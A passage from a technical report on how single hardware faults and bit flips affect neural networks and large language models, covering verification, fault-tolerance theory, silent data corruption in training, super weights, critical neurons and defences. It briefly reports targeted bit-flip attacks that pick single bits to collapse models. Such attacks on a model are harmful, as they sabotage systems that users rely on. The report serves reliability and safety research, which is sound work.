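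Wurm shows that this method does not work for analogue chips, which have many inexact weights. The solver needs linear conditions, but the product of an unknown weight and an unknown activation is not linear. Wurm proves that no rewriting of manageable size avoids this, unless two classes of problem that most theorists consider different are the same. Tighter tolerances don't help. Bit flips are easier to handle because each weight has only a few possible wrong values, and multiplying an activation by a yes-or-no variable can be written in linear form.

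The flip problem is still NP-complete, so the solver's running time may grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) gives evidence that exact verification can be hard even with realistic, slightly noisy weights, not just contrived ones, but only for fault-free networks of the common type that Zhang and colleagues mainly studied.

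Their experiments covered networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons (those between input and output) and 4-bit or 8-bit weights. In the largest networks they checked only a random sample of the parameters, and the results for whole networks stop at 500 hidden neurons. In the table, a task is one network with one input region and one limit on the number of flips. The first row gives the single-flip tests described earlier. The other rows also include tasks with up to two or four flips in the same parameter.

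| Networks | Hidden neurons | Tasks | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit readers (8-bit, fixed pictures) | 30–250 | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Larger digit readers | 300 and 500 | 720 | 612 | 20 | 88 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

The usual measure is the share of tasks a tool settles, and this tool settled 88 percent of those in the second row and 89 percent in the third. These high figures include tasks where the tool found a harmful flip, as it nearly always did for the aircraft networks.

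On the small digit-reading networks, the range analysis took between half a minute and six minutes per task on average, and the solver took under a second. On the larger ones, the analysis took about 12 minutes for a fixed picture and 34 minutes when the pixels could vary. The time limit was one hour. Checking each flip separately on the sampled parameters of the 8-bit networks took 488 hours of processor time, compared with 15 hours for the range analysis.

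Each proof holds only for its input region. With fixed pictures, the tool proved all 80 single-flip tasks on the 300- and 500-neuron networks. Testing could establish the same results, because a fixed picture is one input and a computer could try every flip on it. The 500-neuron network has about 130,000 parameters, so at 8 bits each this would take about a million quick runs. Proof offers more than testing only when the input can vary. With the widest variation in the pixels, the tool proved 32 of the 40 single-flip tasks on the 4-bit versions and ran out of time on the other eight. Those 32 proofs cover only inputs near particular pictures, because nobody can write down the region that contains every possible handwritten 7.

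A pump's dosing network is better suited to this method. If it reads only a few numbers, such as blood pressure and body weight, the region can include every patient in X. The aircraft networks are the closest published case because their properties cover whole ranges of encounters between two aircraft. Their results are discouraging, but the analysis cleared at least 98 percent of their parameters on average. A designer could put only the remaining parameters in error-correcting memory. The network would then meet the strict requirement for that region, as long as F contains only single flips in stored weights.

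Language models are still far beyond this method. The largest in the flip study described earlier has 8.54 billion parameters, about 65,000 times as many as the 500-neuron network, and stores them as floating-point numbers. Zhang and colleagues leave floating-point networks to future work. They consider testing more practical for those networks because a flip can change a floating-point number so drastically.

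*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) analyses the expected error from random bit flips, which gives a weaker guarantee than bounding the worst error. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that a single bit flip can make a 125-million-parameter language model collapse. This counterexample refutes the strict claim for that model without the need for a verifier.

### Many random faults at a low rate

Older theory deals with machines in which any part can fail at any time. In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann studied circuits of logic gates in which each gate independently gives the wrong output with some small probability. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024) describes the solution, which is to alternate steps of computation with steps of error correction. The gates that correct errors are as unreliable as the rest.

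The simplest correction is a majority vote among three copies of a signal. If each copy is wrong with probability a, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3a² − 2a³. A voting gate that flips its own result with probability e therefore gives a wrong output with probability

e + (1 − 2e)(3a² − 2a³).

Suppose e is 1 percent and the copies are wrong 10 percent of the time. One round of voting lowers the error rate to 3.7 percent, a second lowers it to 1.4 percent, and further rounds bring it to just above 1 percent. If e is above one in six, repeated voting pushes the error rate towards 50 percent and the signal is lost. A sharp limit like this is called a threshold.

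Computing is harder than preserving a signal, so a threshold for computation can be lower. Von Neumann's threshold was about 0.7 percent for circuits of majority gates and NAND gates (which output 0 only when both inputs are 1). Later researchers raised the threshold for formulas built only from NAND gates to about 8.9 percent. Tan and colleagues reach one in six with two-input gates by adding a third signal value that means "an error has occurred". Detecting faults therefore helps here too.

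Below the threshold, the number of extra gates needed per original gate to make a circuit reliable grows only with the logarithm of N/δ, where N is the size of the circuit and δ is the permitted chance of a wrong result. If δ is one in a million, going from a million gates to a billion raises the number of extra gates per original gate by only a quarter.

In *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove a similar theorem for neurons. In their model, connections fail at random and every neuron's output also carries a small random error. Simple repetition handles these small errors poorly, since averaging 100 copies reduces them only tenfold. The researchers therefore use a code modelled on grid cells, which help mammals track their location.

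The code stores a number as its position within several repeating cycles of different lengths. With cycles of 3, 5 and 7, the number 52 is stored as 1, 2 and 3, its remainders when divided by each length. If the code uses only a small part of the numbers these cycles could distinguish, most errors produce a combination that doesn't closely match any permitted number. The network then picks the number that fits best. Zlokapa and colleagues estimate that such a network with ten cycles and 3,000 repetitions could compute reliably even if about 70 percent of its connections failed.

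The circuits in these theorems tolerate far more faults than single-fault safety requires. In a circuit of a billion gates with a 1 percent error rate, about 10 million gates are wrong at any moment. Yet the same circuit can fail the single-fault requirement. In the voting example, the error rate never falls below 1 percent because nothing corrects the last gate, and one fault there is enough to make the answer wrong. To avoid this, the circuit has to keep its answer spread over many wires until a more dependable part reads it.

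The faults must also be independent, so a power surge that hits every copy at once defeats the scheme, just as it defeated the pump's limiter. The theorems apply to networks designed to tolerate faults, with error correction between the steps of the computation, and ordinary training does not build in that structure. A trained network may have many spare neurons, but the threshold theorems don't guarantee that it will still work if a particular one fails.

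## What one hardware fault does during inference and training

Nobody can yet prove what a flipped bit will do in a large language model, so researchers flip bits on purpose and measure the results. They worry most about faults that cause silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result without any error signal. Error-correcting codes (ECC) give memory some protection by storing a few extra bits with each piece of data, which usually let the hardware repair one flipped bit and detect two. Arithmetic circuits have much less protection, and a fault there can spoil an answer during inference (the ordinary use of a trained model) or corrupt the weights during training.

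### From one bit to a wrong answer

How much harm a flip does depends above all on which bit it strikes. Many language models compute in float16, a 16-bit format that works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent E and ten hold a fraction F. Together they stand for the number

± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024).

For 0.75, E is 14 and F is 512. Engineers number the bits from 0, starting with the least significant.

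| Bit that flips | 0.75 becomes |
|---|---|
| 0 (lowest fraction bit) | 0.7505 |
| 9 (highest fraction bit) | 0.5 |
| 10 (lowest exponent bit) | 1.5 |
| 13 (second-highest exponent bit) | 0.0029 |
| 14 (highest exponent bit) | 49,152 |
| 15 (sign) | −0.75 |

Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2, 4, 16, 256 or 65,536, depending on the bit's position. Flipping it from 1 to 0 divides by the same factor. Bit 14 has the largest factor, and it is 0 in every number between -2 and 2. Nearly all weights are in that range, so flipping bit 14 almost always makes a weight far larger. A number between 1 and 2 instead becomes infinity or NaN ("not a number"), a code for an invalid result that spreads through later arithmetic.

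Suppose the 0.75 is an activation in Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft language model. Phi represents each token as a list of 3,072 numbers and passes the list through 32 blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Each part adds its result to the list. Before each part, a normalization step divides the numbers in the list by their typical size (the root mean square).

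If the other entries are around 1, a single entry of 49,152 raises the typical size to about 887. Normalization then shrinks the wrong entry to 55 and the others to about 0.001, so almost nothing the model had computed about that token reaches the next part. A change from 0.75 to 0.7505 doesn't cause this loss.

After the last block, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and, with randomness turned off, picks the highest. A small disturbance changes the choice only if the two best scores were close. Even if the choice stays the same, the error may remain in the key-value cache, where the model stores intermediate results about earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If the choice does change, later tokens build on the wrong one, so a wrong digit in the third line of a calculation affects every line after it.

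### Average losses in three models

Huang and colleagues made their single-bit flips with a program called LLMFI. They tested three models (Phi, Google's Gemma 7B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model) on 13 tasks. Nine are multiple-choice tests, two of them multilingual. The other four require the model to write out the solution to a math or programming problem. The program flipped a bit while the model read the prompt, or while it produced either the first token of its answer or a randomly chosen later token.

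The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged across the three models, on two multiple-choice tests (ARC and BoolQ), a mathematics test (GSM8K) and a programming test (HumanEval).

| Task | No fault | Activation flip, first token | Weight flip, first token | Activation flip, later token | Weight flip, later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 76.3 | 73.4 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 79.5 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
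| GSM8K | 61.2 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 60.2 |
| HumanEval | 42.4 | 38.5 | 37.4 | 42.0 | 41.9 |

HumanEval had the largest average loss of any task, about 5 points. On multiple-choice tests the first token is the answer, so later faults can hardly matter. An activation flip does more harm than a weight flip on these tests, but in longer answers the weight flip does more harm because the wrong weight affects every later token. Faults at later tokens caused small losses on HumanEval partly because the model could write up to 512 tokens, and some faults struck after a short program had already ended.

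The effect of a flip also depends on where it occurs. Flips in Phi's first 29 blocks left its ARC score between 81.3 and 82.2 percent, while flips in the last three lowered it to about 80.3. Huang and colleagues explain that later blocks can partly correct an error, and the last few blocks have few or no blocks after them. Within the last block, the most sensitive operation was the one that compresses the feed-forward part's long list back to normal length. Flips in that operation lowered Phi's BoolQ score by 7 points and the other two models' scores by about 10 each. The operation that expands the list was the most robust.

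Huang and colleagues also compared number formats. Integers recovered best from flips, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. An integer has no exponent, so a flip can't multiply it by thousands. Bfloat16 uses eight of its 16 bits for the exponent, and flipping the highest of these changes the value by a factor of 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. Float32 also has eight exponent bits, but it has 32 bits in total, so a random flip is half as likely to hit one.

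In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router picks a few of many feed-forward parts, called experts, to process each token. Huang and colleagues tested a 41.9-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts relative of Phi. A weight flip during prompt reading lowered its ARC score by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary Phi, because most flips struck experts that the model wasn't using. Activation flips did about the same harm in both models. A flip in the router can send a token to the wrong experts and do severe damage, but the router holds less than 0.1 percent of the parameters.

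### What the averages hide

Results for single bit positions suggest that a few flips cause nearly all of the average loss of a point or two, rather than every flip doing slight harm. When Huang and colleagues flipped only bit 14 of activations while Phi processed BoolQ prompts, accuracy fell from 84.00 to 62.79 percent.

For the other bits, the paper reports a range of 80.46 to 92.89 percent. The upper figure is almost certainly a mistake, since random flips would have to correct more than half of the answers the fault-free model got wrong. The 62.79 percent figure fits the other results well. If all 16 bits are equally likely to flip, a loss of 21.21 points from one of them lowers the average by 1.33 points. The measured average loss from random flips at this stage was 1.29 points, so the other 15 bits can have done little harm on average.

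The cache shows the same pattern. A random flip in Phi's cache lowered its ARC score by only 0.78 points. But flips in the cache of layer 9 reduced accuracy to 73.33 percent, almost 12 points below the fault-free score, while flips in layer 8 left it at 82.50 percent. In one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth token. At most positions the answer was still correct nearly every time, but at two positions accuracy fell by up to 10 percent. They suspect that such positions hold tokens the reasoning depends on, such as the numbers in a calculation.

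Accuracy also shows only the net effect of a fault. If a fault spoils five answers and corrects three, it has changed eight, but the score shows a loss of two. The score doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from hazardous ones either. Some of DeepSeek's answers switched from English to Chinese, which matters little in a quiz but could matter a great deal in patient care.

Single-fault safety has to hold for every fault, and some single flips turn right answers into wrong ones. So none of the three models is single-fault safe if a wrong answer counts as hazardous. The averages don't show how bad the worst flip is, and ten random flips per question would probably miss the rare single weights whose loss cripples a model.

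### Checking the arithmetic

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and a checksum can test such a product far more cheaply than repeating it. Suppose the activations A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights W have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product Y has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by W gives

4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72,

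which should equal the column sums of Y. They do, since 19 + 43 is 62 and 22 + 50 is 72.

If one flipped bit turns the 22 into 30, the second column adds up to 80 and the check fails. A similar check on the rows would place the error in the first row, and the program could then subtract the excess 8. For n × n matrices, the product takes about n³ multiplications and the column check only about n².

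This version of the test can't detect a weight that was already wrong. If the 6 in W flips to 14 before the multiplication, Y has rows (19, 30) and (43, 74). The second column adds up to 104, but the check also gives 4 × 14 + 6 × 8 = 104. To catch the wrong weight, the program would need sums of W stored when it loaded the model.

Huang and colleagues propose checking only the operations that shorten the list or keep its length, because operations that lengthen it are more robust. In their tests, checking about 31 percent of the matrix work recovered 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy lost to faults. They estimated the saving by counting arithmetic operations, so the saving in running time may differ.

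Their other main remedy is to generate the first token twice and compare the results. The second attempt reuses the cache, so it adds only 3.37 percent to the wait for the first token. The comparison detected 82.2 percent of the faults that lowered accuracy. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cache while the model was processing the prompt. Both attempts then read the same wrong data and produced the same wrong token, which is a common-cause failure like that of the pump's shared voltage regulator.

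Running the most sensitive operation in 8-bit integers raised Phi's ARC score with a fault present from 81.76 to 83.01 percent but lowered its fault-free score from 85.20 to 84.39 percent. Because nearly all runs have no fault, the change would reduce the number of right answers overall. Including ten worked examples in the prompt instead of none raised the ARC score under faults from 78.46 to 81.76 percent, while the fault-free score stayed fairly stable.

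### How a brief fault enters the weights

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next tokens of some text, and the training program computes the loss. In the backward pass, the program computes the gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the weights.

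Large training runs use thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), divided into groups. Each group holds a copy of the model and computes gradients on different text. The groups then average their gradients so that all copies of the weights stay the same, which means a wrong gradient on one GPU changes every copy. The hardware fault may last a few nanoseconds, but the error in the weights can remain after training and reach everyone who uses the model.

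A random fault during training can thus become a systematic fault in service, and identical copies of the model do not protect against it. The daily checksum suggested for the pump's dosing network would not catch the fault either, because the maker would compute the reference checksum from weights that were already wrong.

### How often hardware corrupts training

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, by Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), cites figures from Meta and Google. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one silent corruption event every week or two while training Gemini.

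*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that ran during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Meta's figures work out to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but they cover only corruption that interrupted training. At ByteDance, only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure.

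Each of the 18 recurred on the GPU where it first appeared, so none looked like a cosmic ray hit. In such a cluster, the usual single fault is a defective GPU that keeps making errors, though sometimes very rarely. On one such GPU, Lei and colleagues repeated a faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times and estimated an error rate of two in a billion. When the correct value was about −8.6 × 10^20, the GPU occasionally returned something near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

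In *SDCs in the Wild*, another ByteDance team (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs. A quarter failed tests before entering service. Another quarter made their first errors within two months, another 10 percent within six months, and the remaining 40 percent only after about a year. When the team repeated the work that had exposed the faults, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others about once in 100 million attempts. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective GPUs. They are a weak way to find latent faults here because a GPU may fail only on particular operations and numbers.

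The errors did not show up in temperature readings, clock speeds or counts of ECC corrections. Zheng and colleagues conclude that memory protected by ECC was not a source of the corruption. Lei and colleagues, however, traced one incident to a single flipped bit in GPU memory that ECC failed to catch. Both teams worked on ByteDance's clusters, so their findings may not hold for other companies' hardware.

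### What a faulty machine does to the finished model

Ma and colleagues studied 15 real machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran identical training on both. Healthy machines gave exactly the same results as one another, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty hardware.

The damage within a single training step was small. When a faulty machine and a healthy one started the step with the same weights, their gradients differed by at most 5.1 percent of the size of the correct gradient. Over many steps, the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy ones, while the loss curves stayed nearly identical.

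Drift alone is an error in the weights, which may or may not lead to a failure. To judge its effect, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) an existing 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks, using both faulty and healthy machines. They also trained a model on a healthy machine with the text in a different order, since engineers choose the order at random anyway. In most cases, the model from the faulty machine disagreed with the healthy-machine model trained in the original order no more often than the model trained in the different order did.

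The one severe exception was on CosmosQA, a reading test, where the model trained on the healthy machine scored 90.8 percent and the model trained on one faulty machine scored zero. The second model's loss had jumped near the end of training, with too little time left to recover. The same faulty machine produced normal models for two other tasks. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, an *IEEE Micro* article that also used real faulty hardware, likewise found that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training is.

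Fifteen machines are too few to show how often the severe case occurs. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulated permanent faults in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. It then reproduced such patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models. Each run had one faulty GPU among 16 and at most one defect, so this is a strict single-fault test.

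Tyagi and colleagues counted a model as good as the fault-free one if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was within 1 percent of the fault-free value. Between 57 and 76 percent of the runs met this standard, depending on model and number format. Faults that occurred in at most one step in 100 did not measurably worsen perplexity. Among float16 runs with a fault in every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, against 28.54 without faults. But in the worst 5 percent of these runs it reached 192 or more, even though they finished without crashing.

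Some training runs ended with normal perplexity but still produced worse models. Tyagi and colleagues gave the larger models two language tests. Models whose loss had spiked and recovered, or whose weights had drifted unnoticed, scored lower than fault-free models. This result is less reassuring than Ma and colleagues' comparison with a different text order, though the two studies used different models and tests.

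The study also ranks number formats for training, with 8-bit floating point (FP8) as the most resilient, then bfloat16, then float16. Huang and colleagues had ranked float16 ahead of bfloat16 for inference. The training ranking is based on how far perplexity strayed in runs that finished. The order reverses if the formats are ranked by the share of the smaller model's runs that ended unharmed, which was about 72 percent for float16, 67 percent for bfloat16 and 58 percent for FP8. With FP8, nearly every run either recovered or crashed. That may be safer, since a crashed run costs money but leaves no damaged model to release.

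### Faults in the forward and backward passes

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) simulated intermittent faults by flipping bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications, using models with between 60 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss. Flips in the backward pass did far more harm than those in the forward pass, because they corrupt gradients directly.

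The damage depended heavily on how often the fault occurred. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model's loss was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with a backward-pass fault in every step, 4.77 with a fault in one of every ten steps, and 4.30 again with a fault in one of 1,000 steps. Training can evidently recover from an occasional error if enough correct steps follow.

Limiting the overall size of the gradients, a common safeguard in training, can make a fault's effects worse. When the size exceeds the limit, training programs usually multiply every gradient by (limit ÷ size). If a fault makes the size infinite, this factor becomes zero, which sets every gradient to zero. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that one GPU in a large cluster could in this way cancel a step's work by thousands of others. The optimizer would then move the weights using only its record of earlier steps.

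Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that the size of a transient fault's immediate disturbance poorly predicts its lasting harm. They corrupted different parts of the forward pass in two small models. Faults in the feed-forward part raised the loss sharply, but later training steps mostly undid the damage. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier tokens the attention part draws on, barely disturbed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. The fault's location mattered much less in the backward pass.

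These studies disagree about the forward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues found it fairly robust, whereas Tyagi and colleagues found that faults in its outputs were among the most likely to crash training. The size of the injected error probably explains much of this difference. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit position in the inputs of selected instructions, while a single defect in Tyagi and colleagues' simulated GPU could corrupt a whole patch or row of a matrix. Xia and colleagues flipped four bits in each of 100,000 values at a time. A fault list for training must therefore specify how many numbers one fault can corrupt.

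### Detecting corruption during training

Watching for a rising loss or NaN values misses corruption that leaves the numbers plausible. Checksums look more promising, but Ma and colleagues could not make them work reliably on their faulty machines. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the faults in those machines lay outside the circuits that multiply matrices. Rounding may also have hidden the faults, because in bfloat16 it can make the two sums of a checksum differ by more than a real fault does.

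Lei and colleagues' detector avoids this problem by adding up the results inside the GPU, where they still have 32-bit precision. In tests with injected errors, this let it detect errors about 10,000 times smaller. The detector also compares the results of calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, training programs often discard activations and compute them again for the backward pass. Without a fault, the two results should match bit for bit. Comparing them exposed 12 of the 18 incidents.

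Altenbernd and colleagues look for sudden jumps in the size of the weight changes and repeat the suspicious step. Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice and watch for abnormal growth elsewhere in the forward pass. They also scale up every gradient by multiplying the loss by 2^15, then divide the gradients by the same factor before the optimizer uses them.

This scaling changes the effect of a bit flip. A bfloat16 gradient of 2^−20 has the exponent bits 01101011, and flipping the fourth of these from the left multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the exponent bits are 01111010, and the same flip divides the number by 65,536. A gradient too small does little harm, because it adds less to the average. The highest exponent bit is 0 in both cases, so flipping it still produces an enormous number.

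| Check | Result | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPU maker's offline diagnostics, tested by Lei and colleagues | Found 2 of 8 faulty machines | Hours per test |
| Lei and colleagues' detector | Found all 8 in ten training runs each | 0.86% in service, up to 2.6% with full checking |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' check, in their own tests | Restored the fault-free loss in three models | About 1% |
| The same check, tested by Xia and colleagues | Removed about 40% of the final loss increase from small faults | 11–12% |
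| Xia and colleagues' combined protection | Removed nearly all of the increase | 1.65% and 6.76% in two models |

The comparison in the first two rows favours the newer detector, because all eight machines had passed strict offline tests before they entered service. The last two rows come from Xia and colleagues' experiment, which injected faults in almost every step. Their protection depends on the faults being brief. Outside the queries and keys, its monitor detected only 17 of 48 small forward-pass faults in one model and 7 of 48 in the other.

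Repeating a calculation on the same GPU and comparing the results can also miss a permanent defect, because the defect can produce the same wrong result both times. Altenbernd and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by switching the fault off before repeating a step, but an engineer can't do that with a defective chip.

Zheng and colleagues instead compare different GPUs. When engineers notice something suspicious, their system, SDCHunter, returns to a saved copy of the model and has two groups of machines repeat the same steps on the same text. It compares short fingerprints of the results to find the group that differs, then checks that group against a healthy one, operation by operation. The system has handled 40 incidents at ByteDance, and training usually resumes within an hour of the faulty group's removal.

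The method requires every healthy GPU to give exactly the same result, so the team had to remove all randomness in the order of calculations. Recording more of the intermediate results can also hide the fault. On two defective GPUs, it made the errors less frequent, apparently because it changed the timing of the work.

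## Individual weights and neurons that a model cannot lose

A random bit flip usually reduces a language model's accuracy only slightly, but some models stop writing sensible text when they lose one particular weight. Such a weight is a single point of failure, a part where one fault is enough to make the whole system fail.

A model with billions of parameters can spare most of them individually, but not every one. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, cite earlier work showing that engineers can delete 30 to 50 percent of a model's weights without retraining it. But spare parts help only if they can do the failed part's job. A pump with a thousand components still has no backup for its flow limiter if only one component can close the clamp. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the intact model predicts well,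 and doesn't penalize the model for relying heavily on one weight.

### What one "super weight" does

Yu, Wang and colleagues introduced the term "super weight" in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024). When they set one weight of Meta's Llama-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 percent, when guessing would give about 29. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing the next token from 1,211 equally likely ones. When they instead set the 7,000 largest other weights to zero, accuracy was still 69.2 percent and perplexity was 6.08.

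The super weight is in an early block, in the operation that compresses the feed-forward part's long list back to normal length. It multiplies an already large activation, producing an enormous number that Yu and colleagues call a super activation. Each later part adds its results to the list instead of replacing it, so this number stays there until the last block. Its size and position are the same for every prompt, so training has adapted all the later blocks to it. Setting the super weight to zero shrinks the super activation by 75 percent.

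Qiu's *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* offers a reason why later blocks depend on such numbers. One huge entry sets the scale for all the others when the list is normalized. Suppose a list of 3,072 numbers has one entry of 1,000 and the rest are around 1. The typical size is then about 18, and normalization turns an ordinary entry into 0.055. If the huge entry drops to 250, the typical size falls to 4.6 and an ordinary entry becomes 0.22. The next part then receives nearly all its inputs at about four times the size it was trained on.

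The loss of the super activation explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues left the weight at zero but restored the super activation, average accuracy rose to about 50 percent, recovering less than half of the loss. They also found that the weight lowers the probability of very common tokens. When continuing a sentence about hot summers and what winter is like, the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9 percent.

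Making a super weight somewhat larger slightly improved accuracy in several models. An entry on the fault list therefore has to state both which weight changes and how. Setting a weight to zero usually changes several bits, so it belongs on the list as a failed weight, separate from a flipped bit.

### Searching in the wrong place

Yu and colleagues listed a single super weight for Llama-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, and between two and six for the other models they examined. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment in July 2026 on five models. In each model, they set to zero between one and six weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. Perplexity rose enormously in all five, but Mistral-7B was the only model from which they removed just one weight.

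The paper then tests five models for which it had no published list: three newer Llama models, a small Qwen model from Alibaba and Google's Gemma-2-9B. Setting the two largest weights in each model to zero had no measurable effect, even though the largest weights in the Qwen model were bigger than those in OLMo-1B, which had collapsed. The paper concludes that the effect "does not universally apply to all LLMs". The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the largest weights in these five models are not critical. Size was already known to be a poor guide to which weights are critical, since Llama-7B hardly needed its 7,000 other largest weights.

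Other searches did find weak points in some of the same models. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, report that flipping one deliberately chosen bit in each of seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with weights in bfloat16, lowered its accuracy below that of guessing. One of the seven was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which the search by size had found no weak points.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, brought Llama-3.2-3B's scores close to zero on most of their tests by masking (setting to zero) about 1,500 weights, or one in two million. Masking the same number of the largest weights did far less damage, so size was again a poor guide to importance. The weights were masked as a group, so the result doesn't show the effect of losing any single one, but it shows how much the damage depends on how the weights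 are chosen. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports the same dependence for single flips. Gemma-2-2B was less vulnerable than the other models tested, yet one of the search methods still found damaging bits in it.

### Three neurons out of a billion

Qin, Yu and colleagues searched 21 models for small groups of neurons whose loss ruins the model (*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, October 2025). They masked a neuron by setting its activation to zero. In Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and by their count over a billion neurons, masking three neurons raised perplexity from 10.23 to about 22,400. The model's scores on seven tests all fell to zero.

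The rise of "up to 20 orders of magnitude" that the paper's summary attributes to this model is actually for Gemma-7B, whose perplexity went from 9.98 to about 6 × 10^21. That is far larger than any model's vocabulary, which means the damaged model gave the right tokens far less probability than a random choice would have.

This result doesn't refute single-fault safety, because it involved masking three neurons rather than one. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for the capital of France while masking its three critical neurons one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 74 percent with one neuron masked and 46 percent with two, then dropped suddenly to 0.0005 percent with three.

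They tested masking every combination of the four critical neurons in two small Llama models. In the smaller model, perplexity was 17.9 with no neurons masked. It stayed below 18.5 when any one was masked and below 25 when any three were masked, but rose to 1.6 million when all four were masked.

These four neurons behave like redundant channels. The first three losses would be latent faults, because a user might never notice a perplexity of 25, and the fourth would then destroy the model. A designer who can't detect the early losses has to consider them together with the next one, as IEC requires for unnoticed faults. The neurons also may not fail independently, because most of the critical ones are in the same kind of operation, in the first and last layers. One defective memory chip could conceivably disable several at once.

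The study also does not rule out that a smaller group of neurons could be enough to make a model collapse. Qin and colleagues masked neurons in a ranked order until each model collapsed, which took between 3 and 45 neurons. Phi-3-mini took 13, although Subramanian and colleagues ruined the same model by setting six weights to zero.

### From 200,000 flips to one

Random damage can also expose single points of failure. In *Rotated Robustness*, Deng Liu and Song Chen randomly flipped bits in OPT-125M, a small language model whose weights they stored as 8-bit integers. Each bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, so each trial flipped about 200,000 bits. The model's perplexity is normally 25, and they counted anything above 100 as catastrophic. Perplexity stayed below that threshold or at it in 474 of 500 trials, mostly close to 25, but exceeded it in the other 26 and reached 6,442 in the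 worst.

Liu and Chen then traced some of these collapses to individual bits. Flipping a single bit raised OPT-125M's perplexity to about 2,480. They confirmed similar cases in two much larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B.

The random trials also give a rough estimate of how rare such bits are. Unprotected Qwen2.5-7B collapsed in 3.4 percent of 1,000 trials at the same flip rate. If each collapse came from a single critical bit, then about 115 of the 52 billion bits tested are critical, and a single random flip has about a 1 in 450 million chance of hitting one. If 10,000 machines each suffer one flip a day, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one flip hits a critical bit within a year is just under 1 percent. An experiment that samples a few thousand flips would almost certainly miss these bits.

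In these cases, a large activation stays intact but magnifies an error in the weight that multiplies it, because the output changes by the error times the activation. In the OPT-125M case, this activation reached about 6 while its neighbours stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same weight error did some 30 times as much damage there. The harm is different with a super weight, where the model depends on an enormous activation and performs worse when that activation shrinks.

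### Spreading the load

The defence in *Rotated Robustness* mixes the activations so that no single weight multiplies a very large one. A small example shows how this can leave the result unchanged. Take the activations (6, 0) and the weights (0.5, 0.3). Their product is

6 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3 = 3.

Now replace each pair (a, b) with its sum and its difference, both divided by √2. The activations become (4.24, 4.24) and the weights become (0.566, 0.141). The product is still

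4.24 × 0.566 + 4.24 × 0.141 = 3.

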